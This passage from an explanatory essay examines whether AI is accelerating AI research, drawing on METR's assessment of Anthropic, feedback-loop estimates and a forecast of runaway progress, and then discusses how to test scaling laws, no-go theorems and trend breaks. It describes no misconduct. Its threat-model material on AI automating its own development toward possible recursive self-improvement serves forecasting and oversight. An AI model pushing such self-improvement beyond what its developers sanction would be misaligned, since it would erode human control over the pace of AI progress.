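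Another kind of measurement tracks who directs the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data, but that the data include no task that AI completed autonomously. At OpenAI, models succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If each task had an independent 86% chance of success, a chain of ten would succeed 22% of the time. That failure rate is a serious obstacle to research without people, but a much smaller one when a person notices the failures and restarts the work, as happens now.

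None of these figures isolates the effect of a better model, but an experiment by METR comes closer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR assigned the models at random, which prevents stronger researchers from choosing the stronger model. Such choices could make that model look more useful than it is.

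### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also looked for the acceleration itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff spent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the following figures.

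| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The second row matters more than the confidence interval in the first, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the method of analysis is correct. At 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

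Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's work gives a reason to take the first caution seriously. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not targeted these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

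METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview might have done unusually well because Anthropic had made a one-off jump in training compute, or because it had caught up with its competitors. METR's finding weakens the first explanation as an account of the whole period, but the second remains possible and fits the lower figure for all developers.

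METR's very uncertain guess is that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the growth rate to about 1.7 times the old one. If growth has settled at that rate, the loop strength is about 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1 but at least twice Naam's estimate. Growth may not have settled, though. A loop whose strength has just passed 1 could produce the same figure while growth is still speeding up. So could a one-off gain from introducing coding agents, which would fade as ideas got harder to find.

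According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz also points out that the released models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Including the unreleased models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model.

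### The evidence Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other companies go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could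 speed up further.

The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence against the compute objection for readers of the public version.

The public version of an earlier Anthropic report, from August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid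 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

### What each side should see next

If the loop is above the threshold of 1, Anthropic's growth rate should keep rising even if its staff and compute grow no faster than before. In the coming year, the company would make clearly more than two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the figure for all developers would rise from 1.4 as other companies adopted similar tools. A loop strength of 0.6 can raise the growth rate to about 2.5 times what it would be without the loop, so a further modest rise would not show that the strength had passed 1.

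If Naam is right, feedback from AI can add at most about 25% to the growth rate over the long run. The speed-up at Anthropic should shrink as one-off gains run out, or turn out to have other causes. If AI alone kept progress at twice the old rate for several years, his estimate would be wrong, even if no explosion followed. Naam should also expect AI to keep needing frequent human help with real research. A series of substantial projects that AI completed alone would count against that expectation, but would not by itself show that the strength of the feedback loop exceeds 1.

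Experiments like METR's pilot could test the 15% threshold more directly. Suppose two models are ten points apart on the index. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, research with the better model would be about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times at 9% per point. Speeding up a script is easy to check, so AI probably helps more with that than with research in general. A result well below fourfold would therefore be good evidence that the loop is still too weak, while a result above fourfold would need to be confirmed on tasks that are harder to check.

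Training loss provides a check that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025, according to METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Larger training runs could explain this even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research. If outsiders knew how much compute each run used, they could use a scaling law to work out how much of the fall came from scale and how much from better algorithms, but they would still need to know whether people or AI systems had found those algorithms.

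## How to test such claims and when to revise them

To check whether a limit theorem applies to real AI systems, Web Directions suggests asking what the proof modelled, which assumptions it needed, whether the systems people use meet those assumptions, and whether the paper disclaims the strong reading of its result. Web Directions reports that the systems failed to meet the assumptions in every example it examined, but it chose those examples to illustrate this pattern.

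A further step is to relax one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.

| Conclusion | Assumption relaxed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer pass cannot leave TC⁰ | Numbers have low precision | The conclusion stands |
| One transformer pass cannot leave TC⁰ | The model writes no intermediate steps | The model can solve every problem in P |
| No certifier is both sound and complete | The score has no time limit | A perfect certifier exists for the limited score |
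| A vanishing share of outside data leads to unlimited drift | Every generation trains on the same amount of data | The drift can stay bounded |

In every row but the first, a realistic change removes the conclusion, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether developers make that change.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone writes the definitions, assumptions and proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. The checker also helps identify which assumptions matter, because anyone can delete one and run the check again. If the proof still passes, it didn't need that assumption. If it fails, the assumption may still be unnecessary, since a different proof might not need it.

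The checker does not test whether a defined term matches its everyday meaning. A formal version of the proof that language models must "hallucinate" would still pass if that word were replaced throughout with an arbitrary label. People have to judge whether the definition captures what they mean by hallucination, and examine real systems to find out whether the bridge premise is true.

### No-go theorems in physics

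Physicists have argued for decades about similar questions raised by no-go theorems, which are proofs that a certain kind of theory is impossible. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", extra properties that would determine the results of measurements. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) recounts how the philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his assumptions already contained the conclusion. Two physicists who didn't know of her objection described the proof as decisive in 1963. John Bell rejected the proof in 1966, and in 2010 the philosopher Jeff Bub argued that Bell had misread it.

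Dardashti separates a no-go theorem into a goal, physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework in which it is proved. The theorem shows that these conflict, but not which one to give up. His main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula. They proved that, under five listed conditions, the symmetries of space and time can coexist with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle but can't mix with them. The theorem largely ended attempts to unify the two, but it relied on an unlisted assumption, that symmetries form a structure called a Lie algebra. In the early 1970s three groups of physicists used a more general structure and combined the symmetries, in what is now called supersymmetry. None had set out to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it.

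Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best read at first as "go theorems", which point to assumptions worth changing. If every alternative to those assumptions then fails, the case for impossibility gets stronger. His examples are mostly theorems that physicists got around, so they don't show how often physicists succeed in doing so. Every attempt to get around the ban on perpetual-motion machines, for example, has failed.

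A method can also work well in practice despite a no-go theorem. *What Good Is a No-Go Theorem?* (PSA 2022), the abstract of a philosophers' symposium, discusses Haag's theorem, which shows that a standard way of modelling interacting quantum fields rests on inconsistent assumptions. Physicists still use the method, and some of its predictions match experiments to many decimal places.

The "go" reading suits AI even better than physics, because developers can give a model a scratchpad or an outside check, while physicists can't change which symmetries nature has.

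### Forecasting runs outside the fit

The basic test of a fitted law is to predict the results of larger runs that weren't used to fit it. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle collisions trained with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. Such tests should be more common. Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed didn't report validating their laws in any meaningful way.

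Researchers who can't afford a new training run can backtest, which means hiding the result of their most expensive run and predicting it from the others, though this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested forecasts of a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute, and got worse if it included only models trained with less.

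The test should match the decision that depends on the forecast. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) used fitted curves to compare two training methods. The curves captured the general trend but predicted that one method would overtake the other at 4–5 × 10²¹ operations, when it actually did so at 2–3 × 10²⁰. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either can move their crossing point a long way.

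A public forecast should state the planned run, the test data, the predicted range and the result that would count as a failure. The Delphi forecast is a good example. marin-community also published the data behind every figure, so outsiders can try other formulas on the same runs.

### Choosing between formulas

Two formulas can fit the same data about equally well but differ in how well they predict larger runs. In Videau and colleagues' own experiments, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss within the fitted range and their formula explained 99.8%, yet the Chinchilla formula did far worse than theirs on the largest held-out runs.

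Videau and colleagues also tested all formulas that add separate terms for parameters and data, whatever their exponents. Suppose a small model trained on little text has a loss of 3.0. Using a larger model lowers the loss to 2.8, and training the small model on more text lowers it to 2.7. Under any of these formulas, doing both would lower it to 2.5, so a reliable measurement of 2.4 would rule them all out. Videau and colleagues estimated the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects across their grid of runs, and found that it was not zero anywhere.

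With few runs, one formula may predict better than another by luck. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore resamples the runs used for fitting 200 times, each time refitting both formulas and recording which better predicts the held-out runs. Winning 195 of these comparisons is much stronger evidence for a formula than winning 110.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) judged its S-shaped curves by how well they fit AI models already in the data, because so few models were available. It forecast that capability would level off soon unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. METR's time horizons kept growing through November 2026. A supporter could reply that such a breakthrough had occurred, so the forecast needed a definition of "breakthrough" that others could apply.

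Epoch AI tested its eight trend formulas by fitting each one to the models released up to a certain date and checking its predictions against those released in the following months, then moving the date forward and repeating. It had decided in advance to judge the formulas mainly on six-month forecasts. To find which formulas were close to the best, it removed data points one at a time, or in blocks, and kept every formula that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. A forecast can then give the range across all the formulas kept.

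Most published error bands are narrower than the range of forecasts from different formulas because they assume that one formula is right. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explicitly states this assumption for its own 90% band, which also treats the floor as known. Mlodozeniec and Frei's bands include every nearly optimal set of constants, but for only one formula. A complete forecast needs both the range across constants and the range across formulas.

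### Testing for a change of slope

To test whether a trend has sped up, researchers compare the fit of a single line with that of two lines that meet or jump at a break. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the improvement in fit has to be larger than chance would produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that its capability index rose 1.95 times as fast after a break in April 2024. This fell just short of the doubling in slope that the paper required to count as an acceleration.

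Searching for the best break date makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. The researcher should either name the date beforehand or use a stricter threshold.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the date. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well 20 models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. One measure was how much computing time a model needed to match a human expert's result. On this measure, progress doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. But the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.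 Both results come from the same experiments, so the claim that "research judgement is improving faster" is too vague to test unless it names the measure.

A break like this can greatly change a forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway progress from better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. The faster trend covers less than a year of releases, so models released in 2027 will be a much better test of it.

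### What a failed prediction refutes

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A scaling law's forecast of a large model's loss also assumes that the learning rate suits the model, the data are of the same kind as before and the code has no serious bugs. If the forecast fails, a defender of the law can blame any of these assumptions.

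Sometimes the defender is right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unknown planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of it. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity.

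The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a series of repairs to a theory progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away failures. Le Verrier's proposed planets, Neptune and Vulcan, were both new predictions, but only Neptune turned out to exist.

A recent example of a progressive repair comes from research on scaling. Earlier work had found that scaling laws fitted to very small models were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues suspected that the cause was poor tuning rather than the laws themselves. If they were right, well-tuned small models would follow a scaling law, and they found one in models with only a few million parameters.

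### Two common repairs

When a scaling law fails for a new architecture, it is nearly always possible to fit new constants, but the new fit gives no testable prediction until someone trains a larger model. A bolder claim is that the new architecture changes only one constant. Suppose the old law is L = 1.7 + C^(−0.15), with compute measured in units of the smallest run, and the new architecture has a loss of 2.6 at C = 1. If only the coefficient of C^(−0.15) has changed, it must have fallen from 1 to 0.9, and the loss at 1,000 units should be 2.02. A measured loss of 1.95 would show that the exponent or the floor of 1.7 had changed.

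The evidence doesn't settle which constants usually change. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues in which better architectures shifted only the irreducible loss, and a 2024 study by Michael Poli and colleagues suggesting the benefit may be larger.

Someone who says "the theorem holds, but for systems without tools" keeps the theorem unchanged and narrows the bridge premise. To be progressive, the narrower claim has to make a prediction, such as that next year's models without tools will still fail above a stated problem size. Theorems about sufficiently long inputs don't specify that size, so whoever makes the claim has to add it.

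Such a test could also show that "without tools" is the wrong restriction. If a transformer with no tools succeeds by writing down intermediate steps, the claim should have been restricted to "in one pass". The narrower claim is also less useful, because working agents have tools.

### Scoring predictions by degree

Strict falsification is a poor standard for engineering because precise enough measurements would show every fitted law to be false, just as no real spring obeys Hooke's law exactly. Rejecting a law over a 0.3% error would mean losing a useful planning tool.

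An alternative is to score forecasts by how far they miss. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

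Comparing results with that baseline matters, and so does repeating the test. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that no team beat 0.25 in the first round and all of them did in the second. Only eight of 15 did in the third, so judging the method by the second round alone would have been a mistake.

For scaling laws, the score can be the percentage error in the predicted loss, compared with the error of a simple rival method and reported separately by how far the prediction extends beyond the data. If errors at all distances were pooled, a forecaster could get a good average by making many easy short-range predictions. A company deciding whether to rely on the law for its next run still needs a cut-off, which it can base on the size of error that would change its decision.

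### When to refit, restrict or abandon a law

With a tolerance fixed in advance, a new architecture calls for one of three responses:

| Result with the new architecture | Response |
|---|---|
| The old formula, with new constants, predicts larger runs within the tolerance | Refit |
| The formula fails, but a property known before training separates the failures from the successes | Add a scope condition |
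| Refitted versions keep missing larger runs, or a rival predicts both old and new architectures better | Abandon the formula |

A good scope condition depends on something a developer knows before training starts, such as the number of passes over the training text. "Architectures that scale normally" is a bad condition because nobody can tell which architectures qualify until the results are in.

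Researchers also need to limit refits, or the last row will never apply. A reasonable limit would be two successive refits that each fail to predict the next larger run. Researchers can still use an abandoned formula for short-range predictions if it still scores well there. The best replacement also accounts for the old formula's successes, as Videau and colleagues' formula does by including Chinchilla's as a special case.

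A change in training methods may justify splitting a trend over time and fitting a new line, but only models released after someone proposes the split can confirm it. A new architecture requires checking again whether a limit theorem's assumptions hold. If the architecture violates an assumption the proof needs, anyone who still expects the limit to apply needs a new proof or direct evidence.
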